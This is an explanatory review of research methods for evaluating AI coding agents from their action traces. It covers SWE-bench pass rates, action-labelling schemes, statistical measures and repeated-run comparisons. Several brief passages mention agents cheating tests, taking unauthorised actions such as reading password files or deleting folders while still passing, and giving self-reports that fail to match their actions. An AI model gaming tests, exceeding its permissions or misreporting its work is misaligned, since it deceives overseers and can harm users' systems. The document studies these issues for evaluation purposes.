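# Evaluating AI coding agents from their action traces

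## What an action trace records and what a pass rate leaves out

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, edit and run code over many steps. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode. A developer gives the agent a task in ordinary language, such as a bug report, and the agent searches the project, changes files and runs tests until it stops and reports back. An action trace is the ordered log of every action in one run and its result. Many papers call it a trajectory, and some call it a transcript.

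Most published comparisons of coding agents rely on the pass rate, which is the share of tasks on which the final code passes a benchmark's tests. The pass rate depends only on that final code. Researchers who evaluate agents from their traces examine what the agent did during the run: its searches, its failed edits, the tests it ran or did not run, and anything else it accessed or changed.

### The agent loop

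*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that produces such a log. The harness, which is the software around the model (many papers say "scaffold"), sends the model a prompt made up of standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this shell command in this folder". The model cannot open a file by itself, so the harness executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool call, which can take hundreds of calls.

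Bolin prints a fragment of a real log. It contains a reasoning entry, then a call to the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, then an entry with the text of that file. The call and its output share an identifier, so a researcher can match every call to its result.

The trace below is invented. The task is to repair a function, `parse_duration`, that crashes when it receives an empty text.

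| Step | Action | Target or command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search | `parse_duration`, whole project | Matches in `durations.py` and `test_durations.py` |
| 2 | Read | `durations.py` | Source code of the file |
| 3 | Command | Call `parse_duration("")` | Error: string index out of range |
| 4 | Edit | `durations.py` | Rejected: the text to replace occurs twice |
| 5 | Read | `durations.py`, lines 20 to 40 | Source code of those lines |
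| 6 | Edit | `durations.py`, line 24 | Saved |
| 7 | Test | `pytest test_durations.py` | 14 tests passed |
| 8 | Inspect | `git diff` | Two lines added |

After step 8, the model writes that empty durations now return zero, and the run ends. Each row has an action type, a target and a result, and the order of the rows matters as much as their contents. Steps 4 to 6 are a failure and a recovery. Step 7 is a check made after the last edit, so it is better evidence than the same check made before that edit. Step 3 also ended in an error, but that error was useful because it reproduced the bug. If every error counted as a failure, this run would have two failures, where a human reader finds one. Researchers therefore need careful rules before they can sort log entries into an action vocabulary, which is a fixed set of action types.

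An agent's closing message should be evaluated separately from the outcome it reports. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. In its example, an agent writes "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

### How SWE-bench scores the final code

Most of this research is based on the SWE-bench benchmark. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (*SWE-bench*, 2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They selected merged changes that resolved a reported issue and altered the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the system under test receives the text of the issue and the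 code from before the repair, and has to produce a patch.

The benchmark software applies the patch together with the developers' own tests. Fail-to-pass tests check that the reported problem is gone. Pass-to-pass tests check that older functions still work, and the original set had a median of 51 of these per task. Every test has to pass. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), the official protocol treats a partial fix, a fix that breaks something else, and a run that yields no valid patch alike as failures.

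The pass rate is the number of tasks whose patches pass all their tests, divided by the total number of tasks. The calculation uses nothing from the trace. If the agent in the invented run had skipped steps 3, 7 and 8 but written the same two lines, its score would have been the same.

Most of the later studies use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. OpenAI hired 93 developers to find and remove tasks whose tests were too specific or unrelated to the issue. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes the newer SWE-bench Pro as harder and closer to long engineering work. In 2023, the best model that Jimenez and colleagues tried resolved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench tasks. By January 2026, according to Anthropic, scores on Verified had risen from 40% to more than 80% within a single year, which leaves little room for the leading agents to differ by score.

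The pass rate has known gaps even as a measure of correct code. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) used a language model to generate additional tests for patches that had already passed. On average, 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the developers' own fix on those tests. A difference in behaviour is not always a bug, but it shows that the official tests accept behaviour the developers might not have wanted. An agent may also have passed the tests by cheating.

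### Model, harness and agent stack

Evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together, as Anthropic points out, but people often attribute the benchmark score to the model alone. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) uses the term "agent stack" for the complete deployed system: the model, the harness, the reasoning-effort setting (how much the model deliberates) and the sampling settings (how random its word choice is).

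The distinction has large effects on scores. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, ran five combinations of model and harness on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Harness | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 78.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenCode | 64.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 77.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | OpenCode | 71.4% |
| GLM-5 | OpenCode | 71.6% |

GPT-5.4 scores 14 points lower in OpenCode than in OpenAI's own harness. Shu and colleagues left the inference settings at each tool's defaults, so a different default effort or sampling setting may account for part of that gap. The gap therefore measures the combined effect of the harness code and its default settings.

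An agent's actions also depend on its harness and effort setting. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its edits through a dedicated editing tool in a generic harness that offers little beyond a command line, compared with 92.4% in Claude Code. With the harness fixed, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.2 actions per task at medium effort and 43.4 at extra-high effort. Evaluators therefore have to hold the harness and effort constant before attributing a habit in a trace to the model.

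### Two passing runs of pytest-7982

Shu and colleagues open their paper with the task of fixing a bug in pytest, a widely used program for running tests in Python. Since version 6.1.0, pytest had failed to follow symbolic links, which are pointers from one folder to another, when it looked for tests to run. The developers fixed this in *Merge pull request #7982 from bluetech/symlink-collect* by changing one line to delete an argument that told the code to ignore such links.

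Claude Code with Opus 4.6 reached a targeted fix in 10 steps, with no failed action. OpenCode with Z.ai's GLM-5 took 49 steps, with repeated stretches of failure and recovery. Both patches passed, so the task counts as one success in each agent's pass rate.

The two runs in this example differ more than usual. Over all 500 tasks, the median run took 27 steps for Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and 33 for OpenCode with GLM-5, and the median shares of failed actions were 3.3% and 8.3%. The agents also differ in model and harness, so the example cannot show which of these caused the difference. Each run is a single attempt, and a repeat might have taken more or fewer steps.

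Shorter runs are not necessarily better. OpenCode with GPT-5.4 had the lowest median step count of the five combinations (14), but also the highest share of failed actions (17.6%) and the lowest pass rate.

### Four questions about a run

A researcher may use a trace to learn which agent acted, how well it worked, how consistently it works, or whether it did something it should not have. These questions need different evidence, and the pass rate helps answer only some of them.

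A pass rate doesn't help identify an agent. In the table above, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 finished one percentage point apart, or five tasks out of 500. A single unlabelled run provides even less information, only one pass or fail. Identification requires a behavioural fingerprint, a pattern of actions that is stable within one agent and different enough from other agents' patterns to tell them apart.

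A pass rate measures only whether the final code does what the tests check. It leaves out how much of the agent's effort went into failed actions and whether the agent had any grounds for claiming it was finished. Those grounds matter most outside benchmarks, where there may be no developer-written tests to check the final code.

Pass/fail data can measure consistency if each task is run several times. Anthropic describes two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. An agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt has a pass^3 of 0.75³, or about 42%. Suppose one agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, while another has an even chance on every task. Both should score about 50% in a single round. Over three rounds, the first agent will pass all three attempts on 50% of the tasks, and the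 second on 12.5%. These figures still measure only outcomes, and an agent that passes five times may have worked in five different ways.

An unauthorised action, one outside what the agent was told or permitted to do, does not affect the pass rate unless it damages the code under test. An agent that reads a password file or deletes a folder outside the project still passes if it then submits a correct patch. It scores higher on that task than an agent that stays within its permissions but misses one edge case.

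### What a trace of actions omits

A trace also leaves out parts of a run, the largest being the model's reasoning. In the log Bolin prints, the reasoning entry consists of an encrypted block and a short readable summary, so outside researchers have only the summary. Badertdinov and Golubev leave reasoning out and limit their claims to observable workflow. Some agents log their reasoning in full, but this is still text the model produced, and it may not have caused the action that follows it.

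When a conversation grows past a set limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, and the model continues from that list. A person reading the full log can see results from early in the run that may no longer have been in the model's prompt, and so may mistake missing context for carelessness.

An action trace also doesn't record intent. An agent that opens a file of login credentials may be repairing the login page or collecting passwords, and the log entry is the same in both cases. A reviewer can establish whether the action fit the agent's instructions and permissions, but can only infer the motive, and an inference from a single command is weak.

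A trace also leaves out effects outside the recorded environment. It records what a tool returned to the harness, so if a command uploads a file, the trace contains the command and the server's reply but not what happened to the file afterwards. More is missing when tools come from outside suppliers. Codex restricts its own shell tool with a sandbox, a set of limits on file and network access, but Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools that users connect from external servers, which have to enforce their own limits. An investigator would need the server's records as well as the agent's to establish what such a tool did.

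### The first trace studies

Systematic work on these logs is recent. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), Bouzenia and Pradel examined 120 runs, 40 from each of three bug-fixing agents: RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. About ten runs per agent succeeded. They divided the runs into 2,822 triples of thought, action and result. Failed runs contained more repetition. In RepairAgent's failed runs, 11.3% of consecutive action pairs repeated the same action, compared with 5.3% in its successful runs. Actions that contradicted the preceding thought were rare, but they appeared in 12 of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs and one of its 10 successful ones. In one run, the agent had the correct patch available at step 6, but then submitted an empty fix by mistake and continued until step 38.

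These contrasts need caution. RepairAgent runs until it finds a fix or reaches a cap of 40 steps, so its failures are long partly by design (40 steps on average, against 22 for successes). Longer runs also have more chances to contain at least one mismatch. The three agents used different models, and Bouzenia and Pradel claim only associations. Larger statistical summaries followed late in the year, including one of successful and failed runs by Majgaonkar and colleagues and a process analysis by Liu and colleagues. Shu and colleagues cite both as forerunners. All such work has to deal with logs that share no common format. Bouzenia and Pradel wrote a separate parser for each agent, sorted the actions into eight categories partly by hand, and set aside the 8.3% that fit none.

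## Measurement studies: turning raw logs into comparable action sequences

Each harness logs actions under its own tool names, along with the text the model passed to each tool. To compare two agents, researchers must first decide which entries in the two logs count as the same action. Bouzenia and Pradel did this partly by hand for 120 runs. Later studies cover thousands of runs, so they sort the entries with written rules, a language model or a statistical procedure, and their results depend on how well that method works.

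### Why raw logs do not line up

Claude Code has a dedicated tool for reading files, while in a generic command-line harness, models mostly read files with shell commands such as `sed -n`. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Opus 4.7 made 90.5% of its reads through a dedicated tool in Claude Code, but only 5.5% in the generic harness. GPT-5.5 used no dedicated read tool in either the generic harness or Codex. A researcher who counted only calls to a "read" tool would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.5 edits code without reading it.

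Edits vary in the same way. In the generic harness, GPT-5.5 made 69.0% of its edits with short Python scripts that rewrite the file, 14.9% by shell redirection (sending a command's output into a file) and 0.5% with an editing tool. Such a script is logged like any other shell command and can be recognized as an edit only from its text.

Log entries also differ in size. According to Shu and colleagues, Claude Code may spread one model response over several entries, while OpenCode keeps the same information in one place. They therefore wrote a converter for each harness that puts every log into one format and rewrites file paths relative to the project folder, so that the same file matches across machines. A single entry can also contain several actions when an agent chains commands on one line. In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) split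 such lines into separate commands before labeling anything.

### One log under two vocabularies

TraceProbe, a framework by Shu and colleagues, sorts actions into nine types: reading files, writing files, searching, running commands, planning, navigating, fetching, reasoning, and launching a helper agent. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts them by purpose into four phases: exploration, implementation, verification, and orchestration, which covers bookkeeping and reasoning steps.

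The log below is invented. An agent repairs the function `parse_duration`, and both sets of published rules apply to each step.

| Step | Logged call | TraceProbe type | AgentLens phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search tool: `parse_duration` | Search | Exploration |
| 2 | Read tool: `durations.py` | File read | Exploration |
| 3 | Edit tool: `durations.py` | File write | Implementation |
| 4 | Read tool: `durations.py` | File read | Verification |
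| 5 | Shell: `git log durations.py` | Command | Exploration |
| 6 | Shell: `pytest test_durations.py` | Command | Verification |
| 7 | To-do list: mark the repair as done | Plan | Orchestration |

Steps 2 and 4 are the same call on the same file. TraceProbe gives them the same type, but AgentLens classifies step 4 as verification because the agent has edited the file in between. Steps 5 and 6 are both shell commands, which TraceProbe also groups under one type and AgentLens separates. AgentLens classifies step 6 as verification too, although step 4 only displays text and step 6 executes the code. If the agent had skipped the test in step 6, AgentLens would still record some verification in this run because of step 4.

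Sahoo and colleagues used context because labelling every terminal command by its tool alone put 70–80% of the states in their reference sequences into one category. Their rules still depend partly on the tool. File-inspection commands such as `cat` and `grep` count as exploration wherever they occur, so an agent that re-reads its edit with `cat` gets an exploration label, while an agent that does the same with a read tool gets a verification label. The second agent would appear more careful because of its harness. Sahoo and colleagues tested AgentLens only on runs from the OpenHands harness and warn that other harnesses may need new rules before scores are comparable.

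TraceProbe records context in separate layers. One layer assigns each step a workflow phase: understand, plan, implement, debug, validate or report. Another records the action's effect. A write "survived" if it persists to the end of the run, "failed" if the tool rejected it, and was "reverted" if a later write to the same file overwrote it. A read is "justified" if it concerns a task-relevant file and "off-anchor" if it falls outside the files that the developers' own fix changed. These names sound more judgemental than the rules behind them, since an agent that improves its first draft also "reverts" it, and reading a neighbouring file to understand the code counts as "off-anchor". Shu and colleagues state that the labels describe what happened in a run, not whether the action was correct.

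Shu and colleagues also have a language model add finer tags, such as "debug root cause". They keep these tags out of their main claims because the tags may change with the labelling model or its prompt.

### Graphs and phase strings

A list of labels shows the order of actions but makes returns to earlier work hard to see. Liu and colleagues convert each run into a graph called a Graphectory. Each distinct combination of action type and arguments becomes one node. Temporal edges connect the actions in the order the agent took them, so a repeated action creates a loop back to its earlier node. Structural edges connect folders to the files inside them and files to the blocks of code inside them. Researchers can use these edges to see whether the agent narrowed its search steadily or jumped between levels.

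Liu and colleagues then assign each node to localisation (finding the fault), patching or validation. Two of the authors and GPT-5 labelled the available tools and commands independently, and the two authors settled the disagreements. Some commands had no single phase, so they wrote rules for them:

- An edit to a source file is patching. An edit to a test file is localisation before the first patch and validation after it.
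- Running Python or `pytest` is localisation before the first patch and validation after it.
- Reading a file is localisation, unless it is a test file and the agent has already made a patch.

The first of these rules accounts for agents that write a test to reproduce the bug, which is part of searching for the fault. All three depend heavily on the first patch, so if an agent edits the wrong source file, its later test runs are counted as validation even if it is still looking for the fault.

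Removing consecutive repeats leaves a short string of phases. In an example from the paper, the SWE-agent harness repaired the same Django bug once with DeepSeek-V3 and once with Devstral-Small, and both patches passed. The DeepSeek run located the file in six steps, edited it once and submitted the patch without a test, so its string is localisation, patching. The Devstral run wrote a reproduction test, edited the file line by line, repeated a failed edit, viewed the file again, made one more edit and ran its test. Under the rules above, its string is localisation, patching, localisation, patching, validation.

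*Graphectory Viewer* (2026), which describes a tool for inspecting these graphs, reports that across 3,973 runs they reduced an average of about 35,700 lines of raw log per run to 34.5 nodes. Graph size also varies with the harness, with Devstral averaging 72.5 nodes in OpenHands and 23.5 in SWE-agent. The viewer relies on mapping rules written for software work, so other fields need new ones.

### Vocabularies built from descriptions

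Rules based on commands cannot distinguish planning from evaluating, since neither has a command of its own. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) draws its categories from 565 sentences in the research literature that describe what agents do. Six authors grouped these by hand with help from a language model. The resulting taxonomy, Act-ONOMY, has 10 actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. The 10 actions include reasoning, planning, deciding, evaluating and reflecting, as well as retrieval and execution.

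Gao and colleagues use a language model to label passages in the agent's written thoughts and tool calls with categories such as executing and reasoning. In 100 SWE-agent runs, 29.5% of the labeled passages were executing and 15.7% were reasoning. In 100 runs of HyperAgent, another system for repairing GitHub issues, the shares were 17.3% and 24.0%. Gao and colleagues caution that the two systems have different workflows and that the sampled issues differed. The shares also depend on how much text the harness logs, since longer explanations contain more passages to label as reasoning, whether or not the model deliberated more.

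*AgentHabit* (2026) classifies agents' habits along 23 axes, including when they ask for clarification and how they acknowledge errors. The taxonomy comes from 408 runs on everyday tasks outside coding. Each axis has a definition, a set of labels and a rule for choosing among them. These habits may extend over many steps, which makes them hard to express as a count of commands.

### Learning a vocabulary from the runs

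In all these schemes, people choose the categories. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, lets frequent sequences determine them. Her library, ProcGrep, borrows byte-pair encoding, a method that language-model developers use to split text into units. It starts with basic actions such as `search_repo`, `read_file`, `edit` and `run_test`, and then repeats three operations:

1. Count every pair of neighbouring units across all runs.
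2. Add the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new unit.
3. Replace that pair with the new unit wherever it occurs.

The process stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size or no pairs remain. Suppose there are two runs:

- Run A: search, read, edit, test, edit, test
- Run B: search, read, read, edit, test

The pair "edit, test" occurs three times, more than any other, so it becomes the unit "edit+test". Run A is now "search, read, edit+test, edit+test". In the next round, "search, read" and "read, edit+test" both occur twice. If "search, read" is merged first, run A becomes "search+read, edit+test, edit+test" and run B becomes "search+read, read, edit+test". The vocabulary has grown from four units to six, and the new units represent small routines, such as testing straight after an edit.

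In Oderinwale's data, the effect is clearest for Agentless, a harness that takes its model through a fixed sequence of steps. Its runs average 13 steps, and the procedure merged the whole sequence into a single unit. At the other end of the range, SWE-agent with GPT-4o needed 49 units to cover 90% of its activity.

### Entropy and the size of the vocabulary

Someone still has to decide when to stop merging. Oderinwale's criterion is based on entropy, which measures how unpredictable an agent's next unit is if one knows only how often the agent uses each unit. If p(v) is the share of unit v in the agent's actions, the entropy in bits is

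H(p) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

An agent that spends half its actions on searches, a quarter on edits and a quarter on tests has an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. An agent that always uses the same unit has an entropy of zero. Agentless searches, edits and tests like the others, but it scores zero in Oderinwale's results because all of that activity is merged into one unit. Entropy figures are therefore comparable only when they come from the same vocabulary.

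To choose the size, Oderinwale uses the V-measure, which researchers normally use to judge how well a grouping matches known classes. It combines homogeneity (h), which is high when each group contains members of only one class, with completeness (c), which is high when all members of a class are in the same group. With actions as the classes and learned procedures as the groups, she defines them as

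h = 1 − H(actions | procedure) / H(actions)

c = 1 − H(procedure | actions) / H(procedure)

V = 2hc / (h + c)

H(actions | procedure) is the uncertainty that remains about the action once the procedure is known. V ranges from 0 to 1. In Oderinwale's tests, V rose with vocabulary size, levelled off between 128 and 256 units, and peaked at 0.644 with 192 units, the size she chose.

The paper is inconsistent about what this number measures. The formulas compare procedures with actions, but according to the chart captions, V compares the groups with agent labels, and a grouping is correct when it puts all runs of one agent together. If the captions are right, Oderinwale chose the vocabulary size that best separates these ten agents. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes success more likely in any later test of whether the same vocabulary can identify the same agents. A cleaner design would choose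 the size using one set of agents and test it on another.

The paper is also unclear about where the basic actions come from. Oderinwale writes that she extracts actions from the solution patches, but a patch contains only changed code, not searches or test runs. Those actions must come from the logs, and the paper does not explain in detail how she mapped them.

### The distance between two agents

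Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two agents' action shares are. The formula takes the entropy of the average of the two distributions and subtracts the average of their entropies:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q) / 2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

Suppose agent P divides its actions between search, edit and test in shares of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and agent Q in shares of (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). Each distribution has an entropy of 1.5 bits. The average of the two distributions is (0.375, 0.375, 0.25), which has an entropy of about 1.561 bits. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is therefore 1.561 − 1.5, or about 0.061 bits. It would be 0 if the shares were identical and 1 if the agents had no actions in common.

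Oderinwale reports a divergence of 0.533 on her learned units for the same model in two harnesses. The lowest divergence between any two agents was 0.250, for a model and another model trained on its runs. These values cannot be compared with the 0.061 above, because two agents can differ in far more ways with a vocabulary of 192 units than with a vocabulary of three.

Shares of single actions also ignore order. An agent that always searches, then edits, then tests has a divergence of zero from one that always tests, then edits, then searches. Merged units recover part of the order, because "edit+test" and "test+edit" are different units. Two small batches of runs from the same agent will also differ somewhat by chance, so a divergence above zero between agents can be interpreted only by comparing it with the divergence between batches from the same agent.

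### How well the labels hold up

Errors in the labels carry over into all of these calculations. Researchers have checked the labels using measures with different scales. Some report plain agreement, while others report kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement rate minus the chance rate, divided by the largest possible improvement over chance. If two annotators agree on 90% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8.

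| Labels | Items checked | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badertdinov and Golubev: primary operation | 500 actions | At least five of six language models | 82.4% agreement |
| Badertdinov and Golubev: mutation type | 500 actions | At least five of six language models | 68.8% agreement |
| Sahoo and colleagues: phase, by annotators | 200 states | Each other (five people, two language models) | Kappa 0.933 |
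| Sahoo and colleagues: phase, by AgentLens | 192 states | The annotators' consensus | 93.8% agreement |
| Gao and colleagues: top-level action | 20 sentences | Two of the authors with each other | Kappa 0.87 |

Badertdinov and Golubev's parser sorts each tool call into one of ten primary operations and adds details such as the target file's role and the mutation type (whether a change creates, edits or deletes a file). They drew the 500 test actions from runs they had not used to write the rules, and the six models did not see the parser's answers. The sample deliberately included many rare and ambiguous commands, so 82.4% does not estimate accuracy on an ordinary log. Agreement was higher for how an agent reads a file (96.6%) and lower for the target file's role (77.0%). Badertdinov and Golubev therefore treat any count that depends on file paths or mutation types as a rough proxy.

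Their audit covers single actions, and they point out that it does not validate measures that span several steps. Errors can accumulate across those steps. If each label independently had an 82.4% chance of being right, all the labels in a five-step pattern would be right only 38% of the time. Real errors probably cluster on a few kinds of command, so some patterns will be much more reliable than this and others less.

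Six models can also agree on a wrong label, because they learned from overlapping text, read the same codebook and saw the same limited information. If a log entry reads `python fix.py` and the contents of the script are missing, all six may call it an ordinary command even if the script rewrites half the project. Their agreement would show that models can apply the codebook consistently, but not whether the label is correct, what the agent was trying to do, or whether the log omits actions.

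The seven annotators in the AgentLens study include five software engineers who use coding agents in their daily work, which makes its reference labels more independent. At least two-thirds of the annotators agreed on 192 of the 200 states. Only eight of those states were implementation, so the check provides little evidence about that phase. Most of the labeller's mistakes involved file reads after an edit, where exploring and checking are hardest to tell apart.

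Sahoo and colleagues' detailed results indicate that AgentLens called these reads verification while the annotators called them exploration. They write the reverse, and describe the error as cautious because it avoids giving agents too much credit. AgentLens found 54 of the 55 states that the annotators considered verification, but it missed eight of the 108 exploration states, and about nine of its 63 verification labels were wrong. On this sample, it more often credited an agent with a check that the annotators did not see than missed one that they did. This matters because AgentLens marks down passing runs for missing verification, among other faults.

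Gao and colleagues report a high kappa, but for material that is much easier to label than raw traces. Their two annotators labelled 20 sentences from research papers, after discussing 30 others to clarify the definitions. Such sentences already state what an agent is doing, while readers of a raw trace often have to infer it. The sample is also small enough that one disagreement changes the agreement rate by five percentage points. For the 46 sub-actions, kappa fell to 0.72.

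Oderinwale reports the lowest agreement. She gave four language models the bug report, the developers' fix and an agent's response, and asked them where and how the response first departed from the fix. Kappa between model families is below 0.05 in one table, and the averages for each model range from 0.12 to 0.16 in others. The models placed between 17.2% and 38.1% of responses in the "compositional" category (right location, wrong operation or order). Oderinwale takes this disagreement as support for learned action vocabularies. But the models were judging how a response differed from a reference, which is more subjective than labelling actions, and the result does not show how well they would separate a search from an edit.

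### Actions and the agent's own account

If an agent's explanation of its work were accurate, researchers could read it instead of parsing the logs. Oderinwale compared agents' explanations with their actions. Precision is the share of actions in the explanation that the agent took. Recall, which she calls reverse follow-through, is the share of the agent's actions that the explanation mentions. As a baseline, she recomputed precision after shuffling the explanations so that they were matched with the wrong runs.

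| Model | Precision | Precision with shuffled accounts | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 0.833 | 0.678 | 0.857 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.857 | 0.732 | 0.833 |
| Claude 3.7 (thinking) | 0.625 | 0.623 | 0.800 |
| Claude 4 | 0.500 | 0.536 | 0.750 |
| GPT-4 | 0.800 | 0.713 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.750 | 0.679 | 1.000 |

The shuffled column is the most informative because most repairs involve a search, an edit and perhaps a test, so an account that mentions all three will fit almost any run. GPT-4's precision of 0.800 is only 0.087 higher than the 0.713 it would get with an account of a different run. For Claude 3.7, the true account did no better than a shuffled one, and for Claude 4 it did slightly worse. Those two models also gave the longest accounts. All six models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may be better or worse at describing their work accurately.

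In a second test, Oderinwale compared how well different descriptions of a run predict its outcome. For each of 289 runs, she found the most similar other run under each description and predicted the same result, pass or fail. She scored the predictions with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Matching runs by the structure of their actions gave 0.347, and matching them by the distance between action sequences gave 0.274. Matching by the agent's narrative gave 0.177 and by its stated plan 0.155, both within the 0.13 to 0.24 range she got by picking runs at random.

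Action records predicted outcomes better than self-descriptions did in this test, but still poorly. The number of runs matches that for SWE-agent with Claude 3.5, which solved 23.9% of its tasks. If those are the runs, and a pass is the outcome to detect, predicting a pass every time would give an F1 of about 0.39, higher than any method in the comparison. The test supports little more than preferring action records to self-descriptions as evidence.

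### Searching a collection of runs

Once logs share a vocabulary, a researcher can search them for a pattern. One of Oderinwale's example queries finds runs in which a search preceded three or more file reads within the first eight steps, the agent then made an edit, and no test ran before submission. ProcGrep answers such queries by matching the sequence exactly. In her comparison, it scored an F1 of 1.000, while six language models that judged the same runs scored between 0.093 and 0.278.

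The perfect score is circular because Oderinwale used ProcGrep's own structural match as the correct answer. The language models' low scores show that they often disagreed with the match, but not which was right in each case. For a query as literal as "no test ran", the exact match is probably right if the underlying labels are correct. But if an agent ran its tests from inside a Python script and the parser recorded an ordinary command, ProcGrep would wrongly return that run, and the comparison would count the mistake as a success. People would have to label a sample of runs independently to measure accuracy.

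ProcGrep took about a microsecond per decision, while the language models took between 0.66 and 1.73 seconds. This speed advantage does not depend on the answer key. ProcGrep also gives the same answer each time.

### Whether the log is faithful

Investigators who check labels assume that the log is accurate. They can test that assumption by replaying the run. They start from the code as it was before the session, repeat every recorded file edit, and compare the resulting files with the ones the agent committed. They then rerun every shell command in the same folder and compare its output with the recorded output, byte for byte. A trace that passes both comparisons is execution-reproducible.

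An unaltered log can easily fail the second comparison. `pytest` prints how long the tests took, which changes from run to run. Commands may also depend on installed packages, network responses or random numbers that the trace does not record. A mismatch is therefore a reason to check the environment before suspecting that someone altered the log.

The first comparison works poorly for agents that rarely use the harness's own write and edit operations, because it replays only those. In the generic harness, GPT-5.5 made 0.5% of its edits that way, so the replayed files would be missing almost all of its changes. For such an agent, the investigator would have to rerun the shell commands and the edits together, in their original order.

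A successful replay is good evidence that the recorded actions produced the final code, but it cannot show that the record is complete. If someone deleted the entry in which an agent opened a password file, replaying the remaining entries would still produce the same files and command output.

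## Repeated-run comparisons of agents with equal pass rates

Two agents with the same pass rate may work in different ways. But each agent also works differently from run to run, so one trace from each is not enough to tell a lasting habit from chance. Researchers therefore run each agent several times on the same tasks and check whether the traces differ more between the two agents than between runs of the same agent.

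### Sixty matched pairs

Badertdinov and Golubev paired agents that used the same harness but different models. Two agents counted as matched if they shared at least 50 tasks and their pass rates on those tasks were within one percentage point. Sixty pairs qualified, with a median gap of 0.40 points. The tasks came from a fixed set of 110 repairs to Python projects from March to May 2026, and each agent attempted each task five times.

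They compared the pairs on six workflow metrics:

- Operational actions are all the tool calls the agent attempted, including rejected ones but not the final submission.
- Exploration share is the proportion of executed actions that the agent spent browsing the project, searching it and reading files.
- Non-test writes are changes to files other than tests that produced no visible error.
- Formal-test invocations are the number of times the agent started a recognised test program, such as pytest.
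- Consecutive repeated failures are failed actions that repeat the failed action immediately before them.
- The unproductive tail is the number of actions after the last non-test write or passing test, whichever came later.

Suppose an agent reads a file, edits it, runs a test that fails, runs the same test again with the same result, reads another file, runs a test that passes, reads once more and submits. This run has seven operational actions, an exploration share of 3/7 (43%), one non-test write, three test invocations, one repeated failure and an unproductive tail of one.

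For each metric, Badertdinov and Golubev averaged each agent's runs on a task, then took the difference between the two agents' averages. They estimated the uncertainty of the average difference across tasks with a bootstrap, which recalculates the average many times on random resamples of the tasks. If the resulting 95% interval excluded zero, they counted the pair as different on that metric. All 60 pairs differed on at least two metrics, and 58 (96.7%) differed on at least three.

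### Comparing an agent with itself

Some of these differences could arise by chance, so Badertdinov and Golubev ran the same comparison between each agent and itself. For each member of each pair, they took four of the five runs per task and split them at random into two halves. They did this 100 times per agent, which gave 12,000 comparisons.

| Metrics that differ | One agent, split in half | Matched agents |
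|---|---|---|
| At least one | 30.5% | 100% |
| At least two | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least three | 0.78% | 96.7% |

The 30.5% is high because any of the six metrics can produce a false alarm. If each metric independently produced a false alarm 6% of the time, at least one would do so in about 31% of comparisons, and at least three in about 0.4%. The observed 0.78% is about twice that, probably because the metrics tend to be correlated. A longer run, for example, usually contains more tests and more writes. Chance still explains very little of the 96.7%.

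The control does not protect against parser errors. When an agent is compared with itself, the same errors affect both halves and cancel out, but they may not cancel between two models. If the parser misses some of the edits that one model makes through Python scripts but catches those that another makes with an editing tool, the models will appear to differ on non-test writes even if they write equally often. The count of non-test writes is particularly vulnerable to parser errors because it depends on file paths, which the parser often misclassifies. The total number of actions is much less vulnerable.

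### Equal totals and different solved tasks

Two agents that each solve 50 of 100 tasks may have solved the same 50 or entirely different ones. If they solved different tasks, a difference in their average number of tests may partly reflect which tasks each agent found hard. Badertdinov and Golubev acknowledge this and suggest a stricter design that matches agents on the outcome of each task.

Even a single agent can get nearly the same pass rate in each run by solving different tasks. In *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced the harness of that name, six runs with GPT-4 on a smaller version of SWE-bench had pass rates between 17.3% and 18.7%. Yet the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once, so the set of solved tasks must have changed considerably between runs.

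Badertdinov and Golubev also describe three tasks that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both solved in all five attempts, using the same generic harness. The figures are averages per run:

| Task | Actions, Opus 5 | Actions, GPT-5.6 Sol | Tests, Opus 5 | Tests, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pypsa-1653 | 62.4 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| ytmusicapi-909 | 67.2 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
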